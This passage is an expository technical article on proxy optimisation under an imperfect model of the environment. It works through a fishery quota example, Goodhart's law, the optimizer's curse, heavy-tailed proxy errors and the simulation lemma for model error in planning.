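# Optimising a proxy objective with an uncertain model of the environment

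## Goals, proxies and models of how the world responds

Proxy optimisation means pursuing a measurable quantity (the *proxy*) in place of something harder to measure (the *goal*, or true objective). For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn tries to raise their test scores, and a central bank that wants steady prices tries to steer the quantity of money.

People who pursue a proxy also have to predict how their actions will affect it, and the model they plan with is never exact. One reason, given by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) in *Embedded Agency*, is that an agent living inside the world it acts on is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a full and accurate copy of it. More data would not remove this limit. The proxy may not match the goal, and at the same time the model may be wrong about how the world responds. Decision analysts, economists, control engineers and researchers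 in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn reward) have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly in their own terms.

### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning has the most complete set of terms. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) present them in their standard form in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The example of someone on a diet can illustrate all of them.

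The *state* is everything about the dieter's body and circumstances today that bears on tomorrow. An *action* is what the dieter eats and how much they move on a given day. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, by which the state changes after each action: for every state and action, they give the probability of each state that could come next. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "eat 500 kilocalories less than you burn". The *reward* is a number for each step, here the weight lost that day. The *value* of a policy is the total reward that the dieter should expect from following it, with later reward discounted:

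value = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, or roughly how many steps ahead count. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

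The dieter's goal is to lose fat, and the number on the scales is the proxy. The *dynamics model*, the planner's approximation to the dynamics, is the usual calorie arithmetic, in which each kilocalorie saved takes off a fixed number of grams. This arithmetic leaves out that a lighter body burns less. Levine and colleagues also define a partially observed version of the problem, in which the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. This version fits dieters because scales show weight but not how much of it is muscle.

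### The two-part identity

Suppose a dieter calculates from calories that they will lose 10 kg. The scales show a loss of 6 kg, but 2 kg of that was muscle, so they lost 4 kg of fat, 6 kg less than expected. The calorie calculation accounts for 4 kg of the shortfall, and treating all weight loss as fat loss accounts for the other 2 kg.

The same bookkeeping works for any policy π. Write P̂(π) for the proxy value that the dynamics model predicts, P(π) for the proxy value that the policy obtains in reality, and G(π) for its real value by the goal. Start from the shortfall P̂(π) − G(π), subtract P(π), add it back, and group the terms:

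P̂(π) − G(π) = [P̂(π) − P(π)] + [P(π) − G(π)]

The predicted proxy value minus the real goal value, P̂(π) − G(π), equals the *model error*, P̂(π) − P(π), plus the *proxy gap*, P(π) − G(π).

The algebra is trivial and needs no assumption about how the errors arise. It matters because the planner chooses π by searching for the policy with the highest P̂, rather than picking one at random. The two brackets therefore matter at a policy selected for looking good, where errors that are harmless on average can be large.

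The proxy gap can be calculated only if the goal and the proxy are in common units. Kilograms of weight and kilograms of fat already are, but test scores and learning are not, so the size of their gap depends on the conversion someone chose. The model error and the proxy gap can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a plan can turn out as expected even when both the model and the proxy are wrong. A shortfall doesn't necessarily mean the planner chose badly. If a model inflates the prediction for every policy by the same 10 units, the result will fall 10 units short of the prediction, but the planner will still have picked the best policy by the proxy.

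Another way to split the shortfall uses the goal value that the model would predict. Using the real proxy value, P(π), has a practical advantage because it is the only quantity that planners can usually get from their own records. They can detect model error by comparing forecasts with results. To detect the proxy gap, they must find a way to measure the goal, and they used a proxy because the goal was hard to measure.

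### A fishery as the running example

Fisheries managers face both errors in a form simple enough to calculate. Let N be the weight of fish in the sea, in kilotonnes, and suppose that an unharvested stock grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K)

This is logistic growth. K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock settles, and r is the growth rate per year when fish are few and food is plentiful. Growth is small when N is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when N is near K, because the fish crowd one another out. It peaks at rK/4, when N is half of K. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a fleet can take year after year. *Designing MPAs for food security in open-access fisheries* uses the same benchmark: under logistic growth, fishing at the maximum sustainable yield leaves half of the unfished biomass.

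In the running example, the true values are r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000 kilotonnes, so the largest sustainable catch is 0.4 × 1,000/4 = 100 kilotonnes a year. The goal is a lasting fishery, and the proxy is annual catch. The manager knows K but believes that r is 0.5, so he or she calculates a maximum of 125 kilotonnes a year and sets that as a fixed quota for a previously unfished stock.

The real stock then changes at the rate

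dN/dt = 0.4N(1 − N/1,000) − 125 = −0.0004[(N − 500)² + 250²]

The bracket is always positive, so the stock falls whatever its size. The time it takes to fall from 1,000 to zero is the integral of dN/(0.0004[(N − 500)² + 250²]) from 0 to 1,000, which is 20 × arctan 2, or about 22 years.

| Year | Annual catch | Stock by the manager's model | Real stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
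| 5 | 125 | 722 | 674 |
| 10 | 125 | 643 | 527 |
| 15 | 125 | 605 | 396 |
| 20 | 125 | 583 | 190 |
| 22 | 125 | 577 | 17 |

By the manager's model the stock drifts down towards 500 and stays there for good. A falling stock in the early years is therefore just what the manager expects to see. After five years the model is out by 48 kilotonnes, which a rough survey could miss. Around year 11 the real stock is losing only 25 kilotonnes a year, and then the loss speeds up because fewer fish are left to breed. The catch is on target in every one of those years. (This assumes that the fleet can take its quota however thin the stock becomes, by fishing longer or farther out. Otherwise the catch would start to fall a little before the end.)

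Even a correct estimate of r would not make a fixed quota safe. Under a quota of exactly 100, a previously unfished stock declines towards 500 and holds. But if one bad winter takes it below 500, annual growth falls below 100, and the same quota then reduces the stock to zero. Recovery from smaller shocks also slows as the harvest approaches the maximum, according to an analysis by Beddington and May cited in *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks*. Under a rule that took a fixed share of the stock, the catch would instead fall as the stock fell.

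The numbers are invented but plausible. *Multispecies fisheries management of the Sultanate of Oman using bioeconomic model* fits the same growth equation to four stocks off Oman. It estimates r = 0.26 for the Indian mackerel, the fastest-growing of the four, and a maximum sustainable yield of about 136 kilotonnes for the Indian oil sardine. Real managers have also made the mistake described here. They set early quotas for orange roughy off New Zealand in the belief that the fish lived short lives and bred quickly. It actually lives long and breeds slowly, and boats had taken much of the stock by the time biologists knew this.

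Some fisheries have collapsed suddenly after years of steady catches. In *The dynamics of collapse in world fisheries*, Mullon, Fréon and Cury (2005) examined 1,519 catch series covering 50 years and found 366 collapses, nearly one fishery in four. A third of the collapses were long, smooth declines and 45% were erratic. In a minority, roughly a fifth, landings looked stable for years and then dropped abruptly. Catch records alone cannot show that an overestimated growth rate caused any particular collapse, but they do show that a healthy-looking catch is weak evidence of a healthy stock.

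Putting a single best guess into the equation also hides the danger from the manager. *Modelling parameter uncertainty reveals bushmeat yields versus survival trade-offs in heavily-hunted duiker* examines duikers, small African antelopes hunted for meat. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the population's parameters, the quota with the highest predicted yield hardly changed, but the predicted chance that the population would survive that quota was much lower. Keeping that chance at 90% or more meant accepting much smaller yields.

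We can apply the identity to the fishery with γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 years. The manager's model predicts a catch of 125 kilotonnes a year for ever, worth 125/0.05 = 2,500. The catch actually lasts 22 years, so it is worth 1,691. To express the goal in the same units, we assume that the fishing community would give up 2,000 kilotonnes of catch, 20 years' worth at the sustainable maximum, to avoid losing the stock at the moment it disappears. Discounted over 22 years, that loss comes to 647, so the quota's real value by the goal is 1,691 − 647 = 1,044. This is 1,456 less than the model predicted, of which 809 is model error and 647 is the proxy gap.

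Even by the proxy, the quota of 125 was a mistake at this discount factor, because 100 a year for ever is worth 2,000. But the proxy favours the quota of 125 when γ is below about 0.93. At a γ of 0.9, for example, a catch of 125 for 22 years is worth 1,127 and a catch of 100 for ever is worth only 1,000. A manager with this shorter horizon and a perfect model would choose the quota of 125 knowing that the stock would collapse, and the choice would count as a success by the proxy. By the community's goal, the quota of 125 is still worse, at 930 against 1,000. The same collapse can therefore result from a wrong belief about fish or from a proxy that counts only catch, and a better survey of the stock corrects only the wrong belief.

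### Measuring optimisation pressure

The damage from the two errors depends on the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the choice of policy is pushed towards high proxy scores. There are three common ways to measure it.

One measure of optimisation pressure is the fraction of options kept. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a regulator who cannot see the goal and so admits only states whose proxy score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps fewer states and applies more pressure. For example, a manager who ranks 1,000 candidate policies by proxy score keeps a tenth of them by drawing at random from the top 100, or a thousandth by accepting only the top one.

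Optimisation pressure also depends on the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Weaker regularisation means more pressure. Suppose the old quota was 80 and the manager chooses the new quota q to maximise q − β(q − 80)², never going above the 125 that the model allows. The manager then chooses q = 80 + 1/(2β), up to that ceiling. A penalty strength β of 0.05 gives a quota of 90, and β = 0.025 gives 100, the most the stock can bear. At β = 0.01 the penalty no longer restrains the manager, and the quota is back at 125.

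The remaining measure is the number of search steps, meaning how many candidate plans a planner examines or how many rounds of adjustment a learning program makes. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a blog post from a Stanford course, gives the example of a neural network trained on ten data points from a noisy straight-line relationship. The error on those points (the proxy) fell throughout training, while the error on fresh test points (the goal) fell for the first 10 passes through the data and then rose.

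The post also explains the turning point geometrically. At any moment, one direction of adjustment improves the proxy fastest and another improves the goal fastest. A small enough step in the proxy's direction also helps the goal if the angle between the two directions is under 90 degrees, and hurts it if the angle is larger. In the demonstration, the angle passed 90 degrees after those 10 passes. One run on ten points doesn't establish a general result, though anyone who has trained such models will recognise ordinary overfitting.

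There is no simple way to convert between the three measures. Keeping the top 1% of a set of policies may change very little if they are all cautious, but may leave very strange policies if the set includes extreme ones. A hundred search steps can cover a long distance or hardly any.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies under pressure comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities stopped relying on direct limits on bank lending to control the growth of money and turned to interest rates instead. Economists at the Bank of England had estimated equations linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. One Bank paper had judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's later paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes that judgement and then re-examines the results.

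Within a couple of years, the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, no longer held. In 1972 and 1973, money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Charles Goodhart, one of the economists behind the original estimates, thought the new policy was much of the reason. Banks, now free to compete, offered far better rates on large deposits, so people and firms held more money at any given income. Critics instead blamed lax policy.

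Goodhart stated the general lesson in a 1975 paper, which reappeared in a later collection as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. Manheim and Garrabrant quote him as saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The best-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, credits that version to Strathern (1997), who was writing about examinations.

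The original is arguably more useful here because it covers both brackets of the identity. The Bank used the money equation both to justify treating money as a proxy for the state of the economy and to predict what a change in interest rates would do, and the equation failed for both purposes.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal:

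- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest noise.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads to unusual states, where the relationship that held in ordinary ones no longer does.
- *Causal*: acting on the proxy, or on something linked to it, breaks the correlation with the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- *Adversarial*: other agents with their own aims exploit the proxy, as in the story of Indians under British rule who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

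The four variants often occur together. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* does not treat the adversarial variant as a separate mechanism, on the grounds that an adversary works by exploiting one of the others. Manheim and Garrabrant partly accept this, since the agents in their adversarial cases also produce regressional, extremal or causal effects. The fishery manager's wrong growth rate fits the list poorly because it is an error about the dynamics rather than about how catch relates to the goal.

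Demski and Garrabrant also roughly order these effects by the optimisation pressure at which they appear, with regressional effects first, at low pressure, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial effects. They offer this ordering as a rule of thumb, without proof. If it holds even approximately, a proxy can pass every test at low pressure and still fail, with little or no warning, once someone optimises it harder.

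## Why the best-looking option is usually overestimated

Suppose someone estimates the value of three projects that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The person picks the project with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85 even though the project is worth nothing. Smith and Winkler (2006) used this example in *The Optimizer's Curse* to show that the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high. With 30 worthless projects, the highest estimate averages about 2.

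The chooser picks the option with the highest estimate, so the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and no option has a higher true value. The winner's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors have some chance of deciding the choice. This holds for any shape of the error distribution.

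The overestimate shrinks when one option is much better than the rest. When the true values of three options are one error standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

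The optimiser's curse applies to the combined error from the model and from the gap between the proxy and the true objective. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences has many more chances to choose one whose value is overestimated because of these errors.

### How much selection delivers

Options usually differ in true value, so the one with the highest estimate also tends to be better than average. For example, if 100 options have true values and errors drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), their estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average each makes up half of the highest estimate,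 or 1.77.

| Number of options | Highest estimate | True value of that option | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A random pick would be worth 0 on average, so selection helps, and searching more options helps more. The disappointment grows at the same pace as the gain, from 1.09 with 10 options to 2.29 with 1,000. The option with the highest estimate is still the best choice based on these estimates alone, but it would be a mistake to expect its value to be 3.55.

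### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction uses a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for an option's true value before anyone has estimated it. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate x equals the true value v plus a normal error with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the estimate:

density of v given x ∝ exp[−(v − m)²/(2τ²) − (x − v)²/(2σ²)]

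The exponent is quadratic in v, so the result is another normal distribution. Its mean lies at the peak, where (v − m)/τ² = (x − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

corrected estimate = m + k(x − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The factor k lies between 0 and 1, so the correction shrinks every estimate towards the prior mean, and shrinks it more when the error is large. In the example with 100 options, k is 1/2 and the winning estimate falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is the winner's average true value. The correction still holds after selection because the estimates alone determine which option wins, so someone who has already taken all of them into account learns nothing new from knowing which option won.

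If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the chooser picks the same option but forecasts its value better. If some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change. With a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6. An estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so it now ranks higher.

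Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme example, in which true values are standard normal and every estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An estimate of 10.4 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.4, because a true value of 20.4 is extremely unlikely. An estimate of −9.1 means a true value of 0.9, so the option with the lower estimate is better. Someone who ranks 100 such options by their raw estimates gets the best of the 50 or so that were overestimated, worth about 2.25 on average. The Bayesian correction removes nearly all the noise and finds the best of all 100, worth 2.51 on average.

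The prior can be estimated from the options themselves. If 100 estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Statisticians do this with hierarchical models. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler also use this approach.

The correction works only if the prior and the error model are right. A chooser who believes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, when the true value is 1, will use k = 0.8. The winner's corrected estimate is then 2.84, which is still 1.06 too high.

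Demski and Garrabrant raise two objections to relying on the correction. The calculation is often too large to carry out, and its result is reliable only under *realisability*, the assumption that the prior covers the true hypothesis. An agent smaller than its world has no guarantee that this assumption holds. Suppose the fishery manager is unsure of the growth rate but considers only values from 0.45 to 0.55, when the true rate is 0.4. More data will make the manager increasingly confident of a rate near 0.45 and a sustainable catch near 112.5 kilotonnes, although the stock can sustain only 100.

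Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that a prior can account for the flaws in proposals optimised to score well under that same prior. The harder the search, the more likely it is to find an option that the prior is badly wrong about.

### A dispute over refugee placement

Resettlement agencies decide which town each refugee family goes to, and researchers have proposed algorithms that send families where a statistical model predicts they are most likely to find work. Two studies reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, but they used a model's predictions both to choose the placements and to score them.

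In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested this method on artificial data designed to match the real setting closely, except that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The method still reported gains of around 60%. They also surveyed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two scored their policies with a model in this way.

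A common defence is to split the data and train one model to choose an option and another to score it. This stops the models from sharing random noise, but they can still share systematic errors. For example, both may be too simple, or both may pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which such errors produce arbitrarily large false gains, even though the models are accurate on past data and the samples are separate.

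The real placements seem to have fared better. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used a method without a predictive model to rescore the placements from one of the original studies, which some of them had co-written. They looked only at refugees whom the agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gave more weight to those whose placement had been less likely. The estimated gain was 14.2 percentage points, compared with 13.2 under the original method, on top of an employment rate of 33.7%.

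Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not produce the original results, and suggest that their models may have been conservative enough to underpredict the best matches. But the 95% confidence interval for the model-free gain runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points, so the test could easily have missed a large overestimate. On a newer dataset, the model-free gain was 4.3 points against a predicted 8.4, and its interval also includes zero. Hybrid methods, which use real outcomes to correct the model's predictions, estimated gains of about 10 points on the original data and 8.5 on the newer set. The two papers are compatible, since the usual method can report a large gain where none exists even if most of this particular gain is probably real.

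### Light and heavy tails

When errors were normally distributed, stronger selection always brought more of the goal. With other distributions it may not, depending mostly on how often very large errors occur. The proxy is P = G + ξ, where G is the goal and the error ξ is the proxy gap. As before, optimisation pressure increases by raising t, the threshold proxy score for accepting an option.

The *tail* of a distribution describes how fast the chance of exceeding a value falls as the value grows. A light tail falls at least as fast as an exponential curve, and a heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has a light tail, and an error more than four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of exceeding five. A power law has a heavy tail, so each further unit of error becomes more likely as the error grows. If the tail falls as 1/x^2.5, an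 error above 4 has a 57% chance of exceeding 5, and an error above 40 has a 94% chance of exceeding 41.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, considers how a very high score is most likely to arise. Suppose goal and error are both standard normal and add up to a score of 10. The probability density of a goal g with an error x is proportional to exp[−(g² + x²)/2]. The exponent is −25 if goal and error contribute 5 each, and −50 if error contributes all 10. The even split is therefore far more likely, and about half of the score can be expected to come from the goal.

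Now suppose that both densities have heavy tails, falling as exp(−√|x|). The even split gives an exponent of −2√5, or about −4.5, while drawing the whole score from one source gives −√10, or about −3.2. The second is more likely, so a high score now comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error. If the error has the heavier tail, the source at high enough thresholds is nearly always the error.

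The post states two theorems about independent goals and errors:

- If the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) and the goal's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor, the average goal among accepted options returns to its average among all options as t rises. All the selection goes to waste.
- If the error's upper tail is lighter than exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, the average goal rises without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit.

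"Catastrophic" in the post's title means no better than a random pick. With independent errors, selection cannot do worse than a random pick on average, because an option with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to pass the threshold and is therefore at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

Exponentially distributed errors are the borderline case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses them for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors average 0.1, the average goal value among accepted options rises to about 0.90 as the acceptance threshold t increases to 1, then stays there. Above 1, no option can be accepted without an error in its favour, and each further rise in t removes good and bad options in the same proportion.

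El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with power-law errors, the average goal rises and then falls back. The table gives an example with the same evenly spread goal and errors of at least 0.1 whose tail falls as 1/x^2.5.

| Lowest score accepted | Share of options accepted | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 0.71 |
| 1.05 | 11% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.64 |
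| 10 | 0.001% | 0.52 |

At a threshold of 1.05, a perfect option (G = 1) always passes, and a worthless one (G = 0) passes about 1 time in 360. At a threshold of 10, the perfect option needs an error of 9 to pass, and the worthless one needs an error of 10. The perfect option is then only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so the proxy hardly distinguishes between them.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no smaller a share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. With a correlation of 0.9, a chooser could narrow the options to about the top half, and with 0.99, to the top 14%. Narrowing them to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a rough guide at best. In the table's example, the correlation is 0.89, so the rule would stop selection at about the top half, but the average goal value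 keeps rising until about the top tenth.

The harmful effect can also start at much stronger selection than the rule implies. In one of the paper's examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, it appears only when selection reaches about one option in four million, so a trial with a few thousand options would not have revealed it.

### The benign, weak and strong cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between proxy and goal among the accepted options. The case is *weak* when the correlation falls to about zero, making further optimisation useless, and *strong* when it turns negative, making further optimisation harmful.

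*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefines the cases mainly by what happens to the goal as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible proxy score, and allows the goal's maximum to be infinite.

| Case | Correlation between P and G among accepted options | Average G among accepted options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive beyond some threshold | Tends to the goal's maximum |
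| Benign | Tends to zero | Tends to the goal's maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Beyond some threshold, stays below a fixed level that is lower than the maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Tends to the goal's minimum |

The same situation can therefore have different labels in the two papers. Independent normal goals and errors count as weak in the 2024 sense because the correlation fades, but benign in the 2025 sense because the goal keeps rising. The power-law example in the earlier table is strong in the 2024 sense but only weak in the 2025 sense, because the average goal returns to 0.5 rather than falling to 0. The later definitions are more useful to a designer, who cares about the goal and not the correlation itself.

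### When the error depends on the goal

The theorems about tails mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, so excellent and terrible options are equally easy to misjudge. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that this is unrealistic, because ambitious plans tend to vary more in their real value and are also harder to evaluate. It also notes that training a learning program differs from picking high scorers, since training favours some kinds of solution over others.

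The reassuring result for light tails can fail when the errors depend on the goal value. If the goal value is standard normal and the errors are independent of it and normal with a standard deviation of 2, options that score at least 6 have an average goal value of 1.34, and that average rises without limit as the threshold rises. Suppose instead that the proxy is exactly right for every option whose goal value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and the other errors are unchanged. The average at a threshold of 6 drops to 0.41, and at higher thresholds it levels off near 1. Selecting hard on the proxy now gives worse results even though the proxy is more accurate, because the best options have lost the positive errors that used to lift them above the mediocre ones.

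El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the proxy's error depends on the goal, the average goal value of the selected options can fall without limit as the proxy threshold rises. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. A designer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

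El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy measures satisfaction correctly but underestimates the drift, which this report calls model error. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the program, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a goal value of 986, while the highest goal value among the settings was 56,539. They call this result suggestive rather than compelling.

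Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and solve two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At high thresholds the average goal is approximately

t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is t/2, the same halving as in the example with 100 options. In the benign case, where a is greater than b, the average value of the goal rises without limit whatever the covariance, while the correlation among accepted options tends to zero.

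The condition on the variances guarantees that a + c, the covariance between proxy and goal, is positive. Without it, the goal can get steadily worse even when every tail is light. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −t/4. However, such a proxy correlates negatively with the goal from the start, and a designer could discover this before optimising anything.

The second case has a light-tailed goal, exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is near 0. At a high threshold t, the average goal is approximately (η/t)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets how fast the error's tail falls. The average tends to 0, the worst possible value, so this is the strong case. With η = 1 and t = 100, the average is about one ten-thousandth if b = 3 and one millionth if b = 4. A larger b means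 a lighter tail, so in this case an error with a lighter tail lowers the average goal more.

This second result comes from a single construction that gives the worst options the largest errors, so it shows that the strong case can occur, but not how often. Majka and El-Mhamdi don't solve any case with dependence and a heavy-tailed goal. They call for measuring how common heavy tails are in real applications, which would also help show how well a penalty for straying from a reference policy can work. These measurements will be hard to collect because ordinary samples contain few of the extreme scores that strong optimisation selects.

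## How planning compounds and exploits errors in the model

Suppose a fishery can yield 100 kilotonnes a year for ever, except that each year brings a 1% chance of a disease that destroys the stock. The manager's dynamics model leaves out the disease. At a discount factor of 0.95, the model predicts a value of 100/0.05 = 2,000 kilotonnes. In reality the stock survives t years with probability 0.99^t, so the catch is worth

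100 × [1 + 0.95 × 0.99 + (0.95 × 0.99)² + …] = 100/(1 − 0.9405) = 1,681

The model is wrong by one percentage point about any single year, but by 16% about the value. The error grows quickly as the manager looks further ahead:

| Effective horizon (years) | Predicted value | Real value | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 917 | 83 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,681 | 319 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 2,878 | 1,122 |
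| 100 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 4,975 |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 years nearly quadruples the error. At a horizon of 20 years, the expected future catch is about 20 years' worth, and leaving out a 1% chance of collapse in one year overstates it by about 1%. The model leaves out that chance in each of the roughly 20 years that count, so the total error is roughly 0.01 × 20 × 20 = 4 years of catch. The exact figure is 3.2, because the stock can collapse only once.

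### The simulation lemma

The manager in this example follows one fixed policy, and for any fixed policy the *simulation lemma* limits how large the model error can be. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, in work on how a learning program should explore. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates the usual version and improves it.

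The lemma needs a measure of how wrong the dynamics model is. The *total variation* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let δ be the largest total variation, over all states and actions, between the real distribution of the next state and the modelled one. In the disease example δ is 0.01. Let η be the largest error in the expected reward of a step, and H the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual version is

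model error ≤ ηH + γδH²

The proof uses the fact that a state's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Let D be the largest value error in any state. Error in the reward adds at most η to D. Misplaced probability adds at most γδH, since a share δ of the probability goes to the wrong states and no two states differ in value by more than H. Error in the next state's value adds at most γD. So D ≤ η + γδH + γD, and solving for D gives the bound. Reward errors add up over H steps. The effect of errors in the dynamics grows with H² because each misplaced step affects all the reward that follows it.

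For large errors the usual bound is far too high. It counts a fresh share δ of misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr track the probability that the model still places correctly. The real and modelled distributions share at least 1 − δ of their probability after one step, and at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. The shared part earns the same reward, give or take η, and the rest can differ by at most 1 a step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

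model error ≤ H − (1 − η)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

When the model's rewards are exact (η = 0), this simplifies to

model error ≤ δH(H − 1)/(1 + δ(H − 1))

The error therefore grows with the square of the horizon only while δH is small. As δH increases, the error approaches H, the largest value any policy can have.

| Error per step (δ) | Usual bound, H = 10 | Tight bound, H = 10 | Usual bound, H = 100 | Tight bound, H = 100 |
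|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

At a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.05, the usual bound on the error in value is 495, although the value itself cannot exceed 100. No general bound can be tighter than the tight one, because the error in the disease example equals it exactly. Lobel and Parr prove this with the same construction, except that in their version the risk exists only in the model. They also point out that such a risk works like extra discounting, so a 1% yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect on value as lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.9405.

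### From one policy to a choice of policy

The lemma limits how much value a planner can lose by choosing a policy with a wrong model. If the model's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most B, it can underestimate the best policy by at most B and overestimate the chosen policy by at most B. The chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, so its real value is at most 2B lower. In the disease example with a horizon of 20, B is 3.2 years of catch, so a planner with a model this inaccurate could lose up to 6.4 years of catch.

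This guarantee requires δ to hold for every state and action, including those that nobody has tried. Developers usually test a learned model on data like its training data, and a planner may then choose a policy that leads elsewhere. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive a bound that allows for this. Let m be the model's error on states visited by the policy that gathered the data, and let s be the total variation between that policy's choices of action and the new policy's. With rewards of at most 1, the real value is at least the predicted value minus

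2γ(m + 2s)H² + 4sH

For a good model, with m = 0.001, and a horizon of 100, the allowance is about 20 out of a largest possible value of 100 if the policy stays the same. If the new policy acts differently 1% of the time, the allowance rises to about 420, which is more than the largest possible value, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for a model that may be completely wrong wherever the old policy would not have gone. When Janner and colleagues measured the error directly, it increased as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

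### When model and reality disagree about the order

A model error affects the planner's choice only if it changes which policy comes first, and even a small error can do that. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation by the order of policies. In the notation used earlier, where P is the real proxy value and P̂ is the predicted one, a dynamics model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

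P(π) > P(π′) but P̂(π′) > P̂(π)

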